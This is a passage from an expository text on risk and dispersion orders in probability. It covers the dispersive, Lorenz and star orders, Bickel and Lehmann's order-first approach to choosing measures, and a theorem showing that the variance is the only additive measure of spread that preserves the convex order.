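The *dispersive order* compares spread without requiring equal means. X is at least as dispersed as Y if the gap between any two quantiles is at least as large for X:

q_X(r) − q_X(p) ≥ q_Y(r) − q_Y(p) whenever p < r.

The interquartile range preserves this order by definition. Γ and the variance also preserve it, because Γ is half the expected gap between two independent draws and the variance is half the expected squared gap. If we write the draws as q(U) and q(V), with U and V independent and uniform, the gap is at least as large for X as for Y whatever values U and V take. *On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering* (2014) points out that the variance also preserves a weaker order, the *excess wealth order*, which compares the average amount by which each lottery exceeds its own p-quantile, for every p.

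The dispersive order explains why spread rises from A to B and then falls from B to C. If X is at least as dispersed as Y and both have the same lowest payout, each quantile of X is at least as far above that payout as the matching quantile of Y, so X dominates Y. If they have the same highest payout instead, each quantile of X is at least as far below it, so Y dominates X. B is more dispersed than both A and C. It dominates A because they share a lowest payout, and C dominates it because they share a highest payout.

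### The Lorenz order

For incomes, the natural order is the *Lorenz order*. One distribution is at least as unequal as another if its Lorenz curve is at or below the other's everywhere. Equivalently, if we divide every income by its population's mean, the more unequal distribution is the riskier one in the convex order. The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation both preserve this order.

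The *star order*, for positive incomes, is stronger. It requires the ratio of any higher quantile to any lower one to be at least as large in the more unequal distribution, so it is the dispersive order applied to log-incomes.

Lando and colleagues use the star order to compare inequality in samples. Suppose we survey n households in each of two countries and calculate both Gini coefficients. If the first country is more unequal in the star order, its sample coefficient first-order dominates the other country's for every n, meaning that it is at least as likely to exceed any given level. A higher Gini coefficient in the whole population would not guarantee this.

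The proof builds ordered copies by replacing each sampled income in the less unequal country with the income at the same population rank in the more unequal one. The new sample has the same distribution as a sample from the more unequal country, and it is at least as unequal as the original sample, whichever households we draw.

The next table shows which orders each measure preserves for non-negative lotteries with positive means. "Yes" means the measure is never lower for the lottery that is riskier, more dispersed or more unequal.

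| Measure | Convex | Dispersive | Lorenz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, standard deviation, Γ, range | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interquartile range | No | Yes | No |
| Entropy | No | Yes | No |
| Coefficient of variation, Gini coefficient | Yes | No | Yes |

Entropy does not preserve the convex order because it does not depend on how far apart the payouts are. A lottery that pays 1, 3, 5 or 7 with equal chance has an entropy of 2 bits. One that pays 1 or 7 with equal chance is riskier but has an entropy of 1 bit.

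### Naming the order first

In the 1970s, the statisticians Peter Bickel and Erich Lehmann proposed choosing the order before choosing the measure. According to Oja, many statisticians had by then stopped trusting the assumption that errors are normally distributed. Without some assumption of symmetry, the mean and the median can describe different things, so a statistician has to say which feature of the distribution a summary is meant to capture. Bickel and Lehmann's method has three steps:

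1. Define when one distribution has the feature more strongly than another.
2. Require the measure to preserve that order.
3. Require it to respond sensibly when we rescale the outcomes or add a constant.

A measure of location must preserve first-order dominance, and its value for aX + b must be a times its value for X, plus b. A measure of spread must preserve the dispersive order, and its value for aX + b must be |a| times its value for X. The rule for location also applies when a is negative, which rules out every quantile except the median.

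The two orders are easy to compare using what Oja calls the *shift function*. Suppose X and Y have continuous, strictly increasing distribution functions. The shift function is

Δ(x) = q_Y(F_X(x)) − x,

the amount we must add to an outcome x of X to reach the outcome at the same rank in Y. Y dominates X if Δ is never negative, and Y is at least as dispersed as X if Δ never falls. If Δ is also convex, Y is more skewed to the right, in an order due to the statistician Willem van Zwet.

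Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is uniform between 2 and 4. Then Δ(x) = 2 + x, which is positive and rising, so Y dominates X and is also more dispersed. In Kamihigashi and Stachurski's example of two normal lotteries, X has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Y has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. Then Δ(x) = 5 − x/2, which always falls, so Y is less dispersed. The tail probabilities cross at x = 10, and Δ(x) is negative above that point, so Y does not dominate X.

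On this approach, a measure of spread need not preserve first-order dominance, because location and spread are different features. Failing to preserve it becomes a problem when someone uses the measure to decide which lottery is better.

Many measures pass the test for each feature, so Bickel and Lehmann compared them by how precisely they can be estimated from data and how well they resist outliers. In *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models II. Location* (1975), they found that, of the three classes of measures they studied, only trimmed means and a few similar averages of quantiles do well on both criteria. *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models. III. Dispersion* (1976) compares measures of dispersion with the ordinary standard deviation for symmetric distributions. The standard deviation of a trimmed distribution resists outliers, but its relative precision can be arbitrarily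 poor. Measures based on the average pth power of the distance from the centre have guaranteed precision but do not resist outliers. Bickel and Lehmann suspected that no measure of dispersion could guarantee both, though they considered trimmed standard deviations, and power measures with p = 1 or 1.5, quite satisfactory in practice.

### Why the variance is special

Among measures of spread that are finite for every lottery with a finite variance, only the variance preserves the convex order and adds up over independent risks. Whitmeyer (2026) proved this in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* and found exactly where it fails.

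Let p ≥ 1 be fixed, and let R be a summary that assigns a finite number to every lottery X with mean zero and finite E[|X|^p]. Suppose R is never lower for the riskier of two lotteries, and R(X + Y) = R(X) + R(Y) whenever X and Y are independent.

- If p is at least 2, R is a non-negative multiple of the variance.
- If p is less than 2, R is zero for every lottery.

Additivity rules out the other common measures. The sum of two independent copies of B pays 2, 4 or 6 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its variance is 2, twice that of B. Its standard deviation is 1.41 and its Γ is 0.75, both less than twice B's values of 1 and 0.5.

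The proof begins with bounded lotteries and a theorem of Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz. If X and Y both have mean zero and X has the smaller variance, there is some independent noise Z such that X + Z is less risky than Y + Z. R(X + Z) is therefore at most R(Y + Z). R(Z) cancels from both sides, as in the proof for the mean, so R(X) ≤ R(Y).

Next, suppose X and Y have equal variances but R(X) > R(Y). Take n independent copies of each, and add an independent risk W to the copies of Y. The sum that includes W has the larger variance, so nR(X) ≤ nR(Y) + R(W), which is impossible when n is large. R therefore depends only on the variance. Because R is additive and never falls as the variance rises, it must be proportional to the variance.

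Whitmeyer shows that R can't be lower than this formula for unbounded lotteries with finite variance. Replacing a lottery's extreme outcomes with their average gives bounded lotteries that are less risky and whose variances approach that of the original. R can't be higher than the formula either. If it were for some lottery, arbitrarily small risks could account for almost all of the excess. Adding up infinitely many of them, each small enough for the total to stay in the permitted set, would force R to be infinite.

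When p is less than 2, the permitted set includes lotteries with infinite variance. Suppose P(X > t) = t^(−3/2) for t ≥ 1. Then X has mean 3 and infinite variance. Replacing every payout above M with the average of those payouts gives a less risky lottery with variance 12√M − 12, which is 108 for M = 100 and nearly 12,000 for M = 1,000,000. (Subtracting 3 from every payout gives a mean of zero and leaves these variances unchanged.) If R were a positive multiple of the variance, R(X) would have to be at least that multiple of 12√M − 12 for every M, because X is riskier than each of these lotteries, so R(X) could not be finite.

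For bounded lotteries, other measures besides the variance are additive over independent risks and never lower for a riskier lottery. One is log E[exp(X)] − E[X], which is about 0.43 for B. The theorem excludes this measure because it is infinite for some lotteries with thick tails.

Whitmeyer also applies the result to scores that equal the payment when it is certain, add up over independent risks and are never higher for the riskier lottery. For p of 2 or more, the scores that meet these conditions are exactly those of the form mean minus c times the variance, with c ≥ 0. If c is positive, the score violates first-order dominance once prizes are large enough, so it preserves that order only when c is zero, which makes it the mean.
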